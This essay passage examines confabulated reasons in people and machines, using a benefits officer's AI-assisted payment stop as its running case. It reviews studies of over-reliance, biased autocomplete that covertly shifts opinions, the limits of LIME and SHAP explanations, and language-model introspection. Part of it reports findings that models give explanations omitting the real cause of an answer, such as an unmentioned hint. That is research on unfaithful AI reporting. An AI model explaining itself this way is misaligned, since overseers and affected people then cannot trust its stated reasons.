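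Jefferson cites a study from the 1970s in which researchers got better results by telling children they were tidy than by stressing that tidiness matters. She notes that the children may simply have wanted to think well of themselves, or to keep the adults' good opinion. The study therefore gives more support to the claim that descriptions change behaviour than to Velleman's explanation of why they do.

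How much control a person gains this way depends on how she describes herself. If the officer thinks of herself as someone who checks the figures before stopping anyone's money, she has to check them to live up to that, and her decisions will come to depend on what is in the files. If she thinks of herself as tough on fraud, she can live up to that by approving every stop. Her behaviour fits her description of herself in both cases, but it is likely to fit the claimant's circumstances only in the first.

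### When an ill-grounded reason helps

In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti argues that everyday confabulation has benefits as well as drawbacks. The panel member who preferred Tim to Arya out of unconscious bias has the wrong explanation of her choice. To maintain it, she also has to believe that Tim has more experience, which the two CVs contradict. But she can also see herself as a competent person who decides for reasons. Bortolotti cites research suggesting that people who see themselves this way persist longer and plan better. For example, graduates looking for work were more likely to get desirable offers if they played down how much their preferences had shifted. This is evidence about motivation, though, and a confident person can also persist with a biased choice.

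A better argument for control is that a stated reason gives other people something to check. If the panel member says that Tim has more experience, a colleague can compare the two CVs, whereas saying that she picked him at random leaves little to discuss. Bortolotti concedes that "I don't know" can start a discussion just as well, if listeners take it to mean that there is still a reason to find. From that answer, the panel would also have known that something unexplained had influenced the choice. When nobody checks the CVs, the confabulated reason hides the bias, and the panel member has no cause to guard against it next time.

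Jefferson accepts that confabulated reasons can improve people's conduct, but argues that the same pressure to be consistent can make it worse. Morally, whether the principle someone adopts is good matters much more than whether it moved her at the time. Someone who excuses a small lie by saying that everyone lies in that situation will find a bigger lie easier to excuse. Jefferson also mentions a consultant who starts by overcharging clients a trivial amount and gradually charges for more and more time. An accurate explanation can also do harm. A man who admits that he didn't stand up to a bully because he is a coward may stop expecting courage of himself.

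Jefferson's warning is about moral conduct, and the consultant may not have lost any control. He may decide exactly how much to add to each bill. So even if explaining a decision gives someone more control over the next one, that next decision may be morally worse.

Jefferson expects the strongest effects, good or bad, from accounts that both explain and justify a decision. Someone who refuses to lend a friend money and wrongly blames her own envy has confabulated, but she hasn't adopted any principle she must now live up to. The officer's letter both explains and justifies the stop, so on Jefferson's view it is the kind of account most likely to affect what the officer does next.

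Doris, who raised the worry about hidden causes of action, makes the boldest claim of this kind. In *Talking to Our Selves*, he argues that people exercise agency when their behaviour expresses their values, and that they often do so by exchanging explanations with one another. He holds that these explanations can help even when they are inaccurate.

Suppose a man tells his wife that he works late because the family needs the money, when he really does it because he likes the quiet of the office. She replies that the family would rather have him home for dinner than have the extra pay. He does care about his family, and he can't keep giving this reason while ignoring her answer, so he starts coming home earlier. His explanation was false, but the conversation it started brought his behaviour closer to something he values.

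The example works because his wife disagreed with him. If she had admired his sacrifice, he might have stayed at the office even later. Doris can accept this, since he thinks agency depends heavily on the people around us. But then exchanging reasons helps only when the other person knows enough, and is free enough, to object. A claimant who depends on the office for his income may lack both the knowledge and the freedom to do so.

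### Does explaining a choice change the next one?

These theories predict that people who explain a choice they didn't make will tend to choose in line with the explanation later. The card trick with swapped photographs can test this. In a 2014 study, Johansson, Hall and others had participants choose one face from each of several pairs, secretly swapped some of the chosen photographs, and then gave them the same pairs again. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps. In the second round, they were more likely to choose a face they had originally rejected if the researchers had passed it off as their choice. They also rated these faces as more attractive when they judged each face separately at the end.

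That study shows that a false belief about a past choice can change later choices, but the effect may be very small. Cushman describes an experiment in which Tali Sharot and others randomly assigned participants a holiday destination and convinced them that they had unconsciously chosen it over another. Participants then liked the destination more, but by only 0.06 points on a six-point scale. Cushman argues that we should expect little change here, because a meaningless choice gives people little to learn from.

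Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether giving reasons for a false answer increases its effect on later attitudes. In their first experiment, 140 people stated their opinions on current political issues, and the researchers secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite position. One group only confirmed the altered answers, while the other also gave arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards, both groups had shifted towards the false answers, but the shift was considerably larger in the group that had given arguments. A second experiment, with 232 people, produced the same pattern.

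The most useful result is that people who had argued for the false answer changed their opinions more than those who had not. People who let a reversed answer stand may not have held the original opinion very firmly, and weak opinions tend to drift, but drift alone would not explain the difference between the groups. Something about producing the arguments seems to have mattered.

It is less clear why the participants' opinions changed. They may have learned from their own arguments, or they may have wanted to look consistent to researchers who had heard them argue. The first explanation would fit Cushman's view better, and the second would fit Altay and Mercier's. The participants also only had to report their new opinions on a scale, not act on them. A change that lasts a week on a questionnaire might not last through a conversation with someone who remembers the old opinion.

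Philip Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall report in their commentary on Cushman that some participants accept a swapped choice as their own, argue for it, and then return to their original choice when asked again. So even a sincere and fluent explanation doesn't guarantee that the speaker will act on it next time.

### Control, or a manipulation the agent has adopted

Suppose a participant in an experiment like this opposed a petrol tax. The researchers reverse her answer, she argues that the tax would reduce traffic, and a week later she supports it. Her support now fits a false account of what she used to think. To find out whether she controls her new answer, the researchers could show her good evidence that the tax would not reduce traffic. If she then drops her support, her answer depends on her own assessment of the tax. If she keeps supporting it only because she believes she always has,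 her answer depends on the change the researchers made.

Even in the first case, the researchers chose which side she would argue for. Lund University's *New PhD* (2020), a notice about Strandberg's doctorate, describes two experiments in which he and his colleagues got American citizens to express less polarised views of two presidential candidates. Many people would welcome that change, but someone with worse intentions could use the same method to push people towards other views.

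People often come to hold views because someone else had them argue for a side. A school debater assigned to defend the petrol tax may be convinced by her own speech, and we don't usually say that her teacher controls her opinion. But the debater knows that her teacher assigned the side, and can allow for this when she makes up her mind. The participant can't, because she thinks the position was hers from the start. Telling her about the trick would help to show how much that false belief matters. If she still supports the tax because she finds the traffic argument convincing, her reason no longer depends on the deception. If she goes back to opposing it, her support probably depended heavily on the false belief about her past.

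An officer can deceive herself in the same way without an experimenter. She may have approved the stop without reading it, written a letter about the earnings gap, and come to believe that she always checks for one. If she now does check, and would refuse a stop when the figures match, she controls her new decisions. Her false belief about what she did on Monday may even have helped her gain that control.

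This makes Monday's decision harder to investigate, because an officer who passes the altered-file test after sending her letter may have become careful by explaining a decision she never made. Her added care also doesn't help the claimant unless the office has her decide his case again.

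## Can people tell how far AI advice decided a case?

The officer saw the system's recommendation before she opened the claimant's file, if she opened it at all. She may have followed it knowingly, because she trusts the system or wanted to finish work. It may have influenced her without her noticing, by making the gap in earnings look more serious than it otherwise would have. Or the system may have displayed a reason for stopping the payment, which she adopted and later gave in her letter as her own.

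AI advice can influence someone who still controls her decision. If the system points out a gap she had missed, and she checks the figures and agrees, she has acted on her own assessment. So if people who get advice decide differently from people who don't, that shows only that the advice influenced them. To find out whether they have lost control, researchers have to give them wrong advice, or change the facts while keeping the advice the same, as in the altered-file test.

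### Following wrong advice

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching from a correct first answer to an incorrect one on an AI's advice. To measure this, researchers need to record a first answer before the advice appears. If that answer and the advice agree, they can't tell whether the person relied on the advice. The officer's approvals are similarly hard to interpret because nobody recorded what she would have done without a recommendation. Refusing recommendations doesn't prove control either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls rejecting correct advice under-reliance, and an officer who refused every stop on principle would also be ignoring the files.

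In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants completed 300 trials. On each, they recorded whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it on about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% when it agreed. People evidently rarely changed their minds unprompted, so the AI's answer must have prompted nearly all the changes. But these figures don't separate good advice from bad.

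In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 tricky two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. The students then discussed five of the questions by text message with a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

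In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% switched to the model's answer if it had been right the previous four times, compared with 61% if it had been wrong all four times. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%, respectively. However, students felt unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% in the first experiment would have switched by chance.

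A third experiment, with 420 students, ruled out that explanation. This time, the last question was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. When students got no feedback, the model talked 38% of them out of their answer if it had been right before, and 48% if it had always been wrong. That difference could be due to chance.

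This is over-reliance by the definition above, but some of these students may have been using their own judgement. Other students in the experiment saw only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer, and 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The one-line message gave students no argument to weigh, so those who switched because of it were deferring. A student who switched after hearing a plausible argument may have weighed it and got the physics wrong. Her answer would then still fit her own assessment, though the model supplied much of what went into it.

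Students were also somewhat more likely to side with the model when it was right. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the model had a track record, they sided with it in 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. They had felt confident about these questions. The difference disappeared on the final questions, where they were unsure. This suggests that people can resist bad advice mainly when they know enough to check it.

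The participants were psychology students with little at stake, and the model was used to try to persuade them, so we can learn little about a benefits office from the percentages. The effect of feedback is more relevant, because an officer who wrongly stops a payment may never find out unless the claimant complains.

### Reported and measured reliance

In Jones's second experiment, students who had received four wrong answers rated the model as incorrect more often (4.0 on a seven-point scale) than students who had received four right ones (3.0), but they followed its advice just as often. They may have partly noticed that it was unreliable and relied on it anyway, so their ratings would have been a poor guide to how they had used its advice.

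*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares how much people said they relied on an AI system with what they did. People who reported more reliance followed its recommendations more often (a correlation of 0.425), but differences in reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the advice. For use of the AI's explanations, the correlation was 0.26 and the share about 7%. Such reports give some information, but not enough to tell which of two officers relied more on the system. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because someone can reach the same answer independently.

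What people say can also differ from what they do in a consistent direction. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI advice, but relied on it just as much. An officer might likewise sincerely tell the claimant that she gives the system's recommendations little weight, even if she relies on them more than that. People also seem to underestimate how often they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use it for 33% of a set of tasks, but the measured rate was 47%. People should find it harder to notice how far an assistant's answer changed their minds than to notice that they opened it.

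### Assistants with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues studied influence that people had little reason to look for. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an AI assistant that, whenever they paused, suggested how to continue. The researchers had secretly instructed it to favour one side. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey about social media.

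People writing with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good for society, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Haste explains only part of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds but persisted among those who took four to six minutes. Survey answers shifted less. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, which are small effects.

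Few people noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Even when it contradicted their own view, only 30% said so. About 34% of people who agreed with the assistant said it had affected their argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed.

People who denied that their opinions had changed may often have been right. If the favourable assistant led only ten more people in every hundred to give a favourable answer, it may have left most people's opinions unchanged. Their denials are less believable as accounts of what they wrote, because the assistant's effect on the writing was much larger. To show that a particular person was wrong about her opinion, researchers would need to know what she thought beforehand, but Jakesch and colleagues asked only at the end, when the assistant had already affected the answers.

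A later study fixed this problem. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others with 2,582 people. In the second, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while those without one didn't change their views. As before, most people who saw the biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

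The first experiment, on standardised testing in schools, is better evidence on whether people were simply responding to good arguments. Participants who read the AI's arguments as a list before writing changed their views less than those who received suggestions while writing. If people had been responding only to the arguments' merits, the two formats should have had similar effects, unless people read the list less carefully. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and they also shifted views among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of them.

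Neither warning people about the bias before they wrote nor telling them immediately afterwards reduced the shift. So an office can't assume its officers will correct for a slanted system once they know about the slant. But the result doesn't show that the participants had lost control of their opinions. Someone who learns that the suggestions were biased may still think the argument against fracking was good. None of these topics has an agreed right answer, so the researchers couldn't see whether people would accept a bad argument as readily as a good one. They could have included suggestions with a false statistic and checked whether people who learned it was false went back to their earlier view.

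### Making the assistant's reasons one's own

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the suggestions influence people's thinking. They interviewed 19 people immediately after a writing task like Jakesch's, replaying each session to help them remember what they were thinking when each suggestion appeared. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from Jakesch's experiment.

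People usually began with their own ideas, but then an AI suggestion interrupted them. After that, they spent less time working out their own views and more time deciding whether they agreed with the suggested text. They often accepted a sentence just because it wasn't wrong. One man had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because he thought these were real problems.

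After accepting a sentence from the assistant, people often supported it with their own experience. One participant found the assistant's sentences about connecting people around the world rather generic, so he added something from his own life to explain why he had said it. If someone later asked for his reasons, he could sincerely and accurately cite that experience, but the point it supported had come from the assistant. He also denied that the assistant had influenced him, saying that he had turned down some of its suggestions.

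Other participants felt in control because they could always edit or delete a suggestion, but they did not control which ideas the assistant suggested. In the larger set of sessions, people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. The assistant could influence what people wrote about even when they disagreed with it. One participant wrote a rebuttal of a point she might not otherwise have discussed.

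Most of these writers read what they accepted. They took about 31% of their text from the assistant on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, and Bhat and colleagues attribute much of the difference to time spent evaluating suggestions. However, two of the people interviewed said they started trusting the assistant after a few sentences and began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end, which is close to nominal review.

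The interviewer paused the replay at each suggestion and asked people what it had made them think, which may have led them to give the suggestions too much credit. This is less worrying because what people wrote in the other sessions matched what the assistant suggested, and that evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

Something similar may happen at the benefits office. If the screen shows "stop: earnings gap", a conscientious officer may open the file to check for the gap rather than to decide what should happen to the payment. She finds the gap, notices the unanswered letters herself, and approves the stop. She has checked and believes every reason in her letter. She would have refused if the gap had not been there, so she has some control. But she may not have looked for anything in the claimant's favour, such as a note that he was in hospital when the letters arrived. To find out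 whether she had, a tester would have to add a fact like that to the file, because removing the gap would not show whether she looked for such facts.

### Having to give a reason

Requiring officers to justify each decision may not be enough to stop them from deferring to AI advice. Jones's students had to submit a reason with every updated answer, and most still followed a model that had been wrong four times. The study doesn't show whether asking for a reason reduces deference, because it had no group that could answer without giving one. A student who has just heard the model's argument can also repeat it as her reason.

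Older research suggests that it matters when people learn they will have to justify their judgments. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave people the evidence in a murder case. The evidence they read first had too much influence on their judgments. This effect disappeared if they knew before reading that they would have to justify their judgment, but not if they learned it only afterward. The study did not involve AI, but an AI recommendation shown before the case file could act as a similar first impression.

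Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied automated advice in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task. People whom they held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss events that the automated aid had failed to flag, and less likely to mistakenly follow the aid when other information contradicted it.

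These results support telling officers in advance that they will have to justify their decisions. If officers are asked for reasons only when a complaint arrives, the request comes too late to affect how they read the file. Even a warning might not help if an officer thinks her manager trusts the system, since following the recommendation may then be the easiest decision to defend. An office could test whether warnings help by putting some wrong recommendations in the queue and warning only half its officers.

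### When the advice comes with an explanation

Many systems display reasons for their recommendations, partly so that people can catch mistakes, and some people do use them this way. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants mentioned treating logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the AI's decision was unreliable, and some who saw what the system was uncertain about used this to judge when to trust it less. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. Since people had both, the reflection may have helped more than the explanations.

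Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. More students gave up correct answers when Jones's model could offer arguments than when it gave only an answer, although trying to persuade someone in conversation goes well beyond showing a short explanation on a screen. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people check its reasoning less carefully. An officer who already suspects a claimant may therefore check the system's explanation least carefully when the system recommends stopping his payment.

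Across many studies, the average benefit has been disappointing. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 experimental studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the quality of decisions. They think researchers should first work out how much an explanation could possibly help. To do this, they imagine an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of whatever information she has, and calculate

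potential value = R(case) − R(no case)

where R(case) is how well she would do on average after seeing the details of each case, and R(no case) is how well she would do knowing only how common each outcome is. If the difference is small, nobody has much to gain from studying individual cases, with or without an explanation.

They also prove that an explanation computed only from the case and the AI's prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both, because it adds no information about the right answer. So if it helps a real person, it must do so by changing how she uses the information she already has. It might improve her own assessment by drawing her attention to a figure she overlooked. It might also just make her more willing to accept the prediction.

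Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two earlier studies. In the first, people tried to tell deceptive hotel reviews from genuine ones. They did this poorly on their own, so they had plenty of room to improve. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, showing them similar reviews raised it by about 8, and highlighting random words raised it by about 7. These estimates are uncertain enough that the real highlights may have been little better than the random ones. In the second study, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points, probably because they added little information that people's own judgments didn't already reflect.

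The random highlights can't have shown anyone which words mattered. They may have made people read more closely, or made the AI look more credible. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by accuracy alone. Suppose an AI is right about 85 of 100 reviews, and a person who would get 60 right on her own starts accepting all its answers. Her accuracy rises by 25 points, but she accepts all 15 of its mistakes. Someone who improved by reading more closely would reject some of them, so researchers would have to look separately at the reviews the AI got wrong.

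## Do machine explanations report what produced the output?

Random highlights seem to have helped people judge hotel reviews almost as much as real ones did, so an explanation can appear useful without showing how the system reached its answer. The claimant needs to know what led to the recommendation. If the officer copied "earnings gap" from her screen into her letter, the letter is right about that only if the screen was right.

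An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the output, and merely plausible if it only sounds as though it does. The reasons on the officer's screen could come from a separate program that probes the system from outside. If the system is a language model, it could also generate them itself when asked why it recommended a stop.

### Fitting a simple formula around one file

Many systems that learn from data combine so many factors that nobody can follow the calculation. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains an output without following the calculation, by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, gives the example of a system that distinguishes flu from food poisoning, for which LIME might produce the explanation "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu".

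Suppose the benefits system gives each file a score from 0 to 100 and recommends a stop at 55 or above. The claimant's file, with a £300 gap in earnings and two unanswered letters, scores 80. LIME makes many altered copies of the file, runs the system on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies that are most like the original. If a £280 gap scores 78 and a £320 gap scores 82, it might arrive at

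score ≈ 50 + 0.1 × gap in pounds

The formula is accurate for files very like this one, where another £10 would add a point. But the claimant wants to know what would have happened if payslips had closed the gap. The formula gives 50, which is below the threshold. The system might give 60, because it treats unanswered letters alone as enough for a stop. LIME gave little weight to files with no gap when it fitted the formula, because they are so unlike his.

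The system contains no such formula, so LIME has to infer the basis for the system's output from outside, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people infer the basis for their own decisions. Peters quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the original model, making the original unnecessary.

### Dividing a score among the features

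SHAP, another widely used method, borrows from game theory a rule for sharing the proceeds of joint work. It takes the difference between this file's score and the average score, and divides it among the features of the file. Feature *j* receives

Φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here *d* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features without *j*. The term v(S) is the average score when the features in *S* have their values in this file and the others vary as they do among claimants generally. In effect, SHAP fixes the features at their values in this file one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much v changes when *j* is fixed.

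The arithmetic is easy with two yes-or-no features. The table gives the scores two invented systems assign to the four kinds of file, which are equally common.

| File | System that stops on either ground | System that needs both grounds |
|---|---|---|
| No gap, letters answered | 0 | 40 |
| Gap only | 60 | 40 |
| Unanswered letters only | 60 | 40 |
| Gap and unanswered letters | 80 | 80 |

Both systems have an average score of 50. In the system that stops on either ground, files with a gap average 70, so revealing the gap first adds 20 points. Revealing it after the letters adds 10, raising the score from 70 to 80. The gap's share is the average of these two increases, 15 points. In the system that needs both grounds, revealing the gap adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is again 15. The letters also receive 15 in each system, and the two shares add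 up to the 30 points by which the claimant's file exceeds the average.

The claimant would therefore get the same explanation from either system, and SHAP would have calculated it correctly. Yet if he had sent payslips, one system would have scored him 60 and still recommended a stop, while the other would have scored him 40 and let the payment continue. He can't tell from the explanation whether sending payslips would have changed the recommendation, though he can rule out a system that ignores the letters, because their share would then be zero.

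### When an explanation carries information

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this kind of worry in a set of theorems. In its setup, a person knows only that a system belongs to some large set of possible systems. She learns the system's score for one file and discards every system that would have scored the file differently. Then she receives an explanation of the score and discards every system whose score would have been explained differently. The paper counts the explanation as informative only if the remaining systems are less flexible as a group than those left after she learned the score.

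They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity. Draw *n* files at random and toss a coin for each, writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The complexity of a set of systems *F* is

R(F) = average of the largest value, over all *f* in *F*, of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)

where σᵢ is the coin toss for file xᵢ. The value is high when the set contains a system to match any pattern of tosses. If it is just as high after the explanation, the system could still do almost anything with other files.

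This requirement is stricter than faithfulness. An explanation that only repeats the score is perfectly faithful, but it leaves the set unchanged. An explanation that someone makes up without looking at the system also leaves the set unchanged.

The table shows what Günther and colleagues proved about four common kinds of explanation. A decision tree sorts files by a series of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the largest number of questions used to sort any one file.

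| Explanation | Uninformative if one knows only that | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: how the score responds to tiny changes, which LIME approximates | the score varies smoothly | the slopes have a known limit and change slowly |
| SHAP | the system is a decision tree of any depth | the depth has a known limit |
| Anchor: a rule that most files with the same result satisfy, such as "gap over £200" | the system is a tree of any depth and the rule has exceptions | the depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
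| Counterfactual: an altered file with a different result | the system is a tree of any depth | the depth has a known limit, or no closer file has a different result |

The gradient result is the easiest to understand. If a score can have tiny, steep wiggles, its slope at one point can't be used to predict how it changes away from that point. The SHAP result is more surprising, because SHAP uses scores from across the range of possible files. But the shares for one file depend only on the overall average score and on the scores of files that match it exactly in at least one feature. When features are exact amounts, such as earnings to the penny, a randomly drawn file will hardly ever match. A deep enough tree can score all the other files in any way and still produce the same shares.

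Günther and colleagues conclude that an auditor can deduce nothing tangible from such explanations unless the developer vouches that the system is simple or that the explanation stays much the same for similar files. They find it hard to imagine that current methods are suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses. The theorems hold even when the developer acts in good faith and the program calculates everything perfectly.

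An office could object that its system is nothing like the most erratic system in the set. That is probably true of many systems, but the auditor can't confirm it from the explanation. She would have to inspect the system or test it on other files. The definition is also easy to meet, because any reduction in flexibility counts, however small. Günther and colleagues admit that they cannot yet measure how much an explanation reveals. So an explanation could meet their definition and still leave the claimant unable to tell whether his payslips would have saved his payment.

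The counterfactual with a guarantee comes closest to what he needs, because it describes a range of files that the system would have treated the same way. It is related to the altered-file test. But in practice, programs usually search for a nearby file with a different result and can't guarantee that there is no closer one.

### Simplified explanations and false ones

Cardiff University's blog post *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) defends the outside methods. A driver can truthfully explain that the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch, without describing nearly everything about how engines work. Engineers can use Newton's physics, which later physics has corrected, to explain why a bridge will collapse under a certain load. On this view, omitting a detail makes an explanation false only if the detail affects which change would have produced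 a different result.

That is the right test, and the LIME formula for the claimant's file fails it. The formula leaves out that unanswered letters are enough on their own to decide the outcome, which determines whether payslips would have helped. The post concedes that these methods sometimes make this kind of error, and that it is fair to ask how to detect it. Peters describes a case in which detecting it would be hard. A system uses ethnicity to predict who will reoffend, but the explanation cites age. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation predicts the system's output fairly well even though it is wrong about what the system uses.

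In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation built by a different program rather than the decision, and that nearly identical files can receive very different explanations. Using a benefits case as an example, he proposes that experts write down the relevant factors and how they depend on one another before the system decides anything. A language model reads the file, this fixed structure does the reasoning, and another language model puts the result into words.

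With a structure like that, the office could calculate what outcome a different file would have led to, which is an advantage. But the claimant would still depend on a language model to read his payslips correctly, and Leonelli acknowledges that translating documents into the structure is an unsolved problem. The explanation the claimant receives would again come from a different program than the one that did the reasoning.

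In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) distinguish explanations by where their information comes from. They call an explanation introspective if it comes from the process that made the decision, and a post-hoc rationalisation if it comes from something that observed the process from outside. They think the second kind is good enough when an owner wonders why a service robot took a detour, but not for investigating a fault or holding someone to account. They also warn that the person who receives an explanation may be unable to tell which kind it is. The claimant who receives the officer's letter is in the same position.

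### Asking a language model why

A language model's explanation of its own choice isn't necessarily introspective in Sheh and Monteath's sense, since people also explain their own choices and sometimes confabulate. Turpin and colleagues (2023, cited in *Latent Introspection*, 2026) showed that models do something similar. When a misleading feature of the prompt drove a model's answer, the model gave other grounds in its explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that models trained to write out their reasoning before answering often used a hint in the question without mentioning it.

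In such studies, researchers plant one cause of the answer, so they can catch an explanation that omits it, but they can't easily measure how accurate a partly right explanation is. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) measured this by comparing the weights that models reported with weights estimated from the models' choices, much as Morris and colleagues did with people.

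Researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom faced one type of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and for each character the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They then trained two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. When the models later chose between new options on a character's behalf, the weights estimated from their choices correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 and 0.87.

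In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models couldn't have guessed the weights by common sense, because a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They also couldn't have inferred them from earlier choices, because the conversations contained none. Without the training, the models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01.

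Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also report that the training improved the models' accuracy about preferences that nobody had deliberately given them.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the real weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means about 55%. The reports are much more accurate than invented ones would be, and the improvement suggests that untrained models have more information about their own choices than they report, or at least can learn to report more. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether any of this is introspection. Training the models to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught them to describe Macbeth's tastes, without their using any information about how they choose. Like Morris's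 participants, the models described a general policy, not their reasons for rejecting a particular condo.

### Whether a model recognises words as its own

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a higher standard for introspection. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not infer the state from text it has already written, because any reader could do the same. Lindsey also wants the model to have registered the state before reporting it, though he admits he cannot show this directly.

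Lindsey tested whether a model's reports about its internal state depend on that state by changing it. Each word a language model processes produces a pattern of numerical activity inside it. Lindsey recorded the pattern for a particular concept and later added it to the model's activity while the model was processing unrelated text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, made by his employer, Anthropic, detected an addition and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings.

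Another of his experiments resembles the one with swapped photographs. He gave a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the reply himself with a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The model usually answered that it was an accident. It could have inferred this from the conversation alone, since "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence.

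So Lindsey repeated the test, but added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity while it read the sentence. Now the model often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason why it had come to mind. Adding the pattern for a random word did not have this effect, nor did adding the "bread" pattern after the reply. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its state before the word appeared, and not only on what the conversation looked like afterwards.

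The participants who accepted the wrong photograph and the model that accepted "bread" both explained something they hadn't chosen. But Johansson and colleagues changed only the outcome, and most people didn't notice, whereas the model usually disowned the changed word unless Lindsey also altered its earlier state. The model's task was easier in two ways. A random word is much easier to spot than one woman's face in place of another's, and Lindsey asked directly whether the reply was an accident, while the question about the photographs took the choice for granted. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model has more self-knowledge than people do. Lindsey's experiment also tests only whether a model recognises an output as its own, not whether it can correctly report why it produced it.

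Lindsey calls the abilities he found "highly unreliable" and says that failure is still the norm. Later results are also mixed. *Latent Introspection* replicated the detection of added concepts in Qwen-32B, a model anyone can download and inspect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a replication by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald in which models often detected that something was unusual but gave a made-up answer about what it was. It also cites work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect added concepts with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of concepts not used in the training.

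A model's predictions can also depend on whose text it is reading, even when no one asks it who wrote the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that, after training as assistants, models were much more certain about the next word when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. They could also report that someone had inserted text into their replies, but these reports relied on a different mechanism, which became active only just before the model had to answer the question. So a model's correct answer that it didn't write a passage may have little to do with whatever made it process that passage differently.

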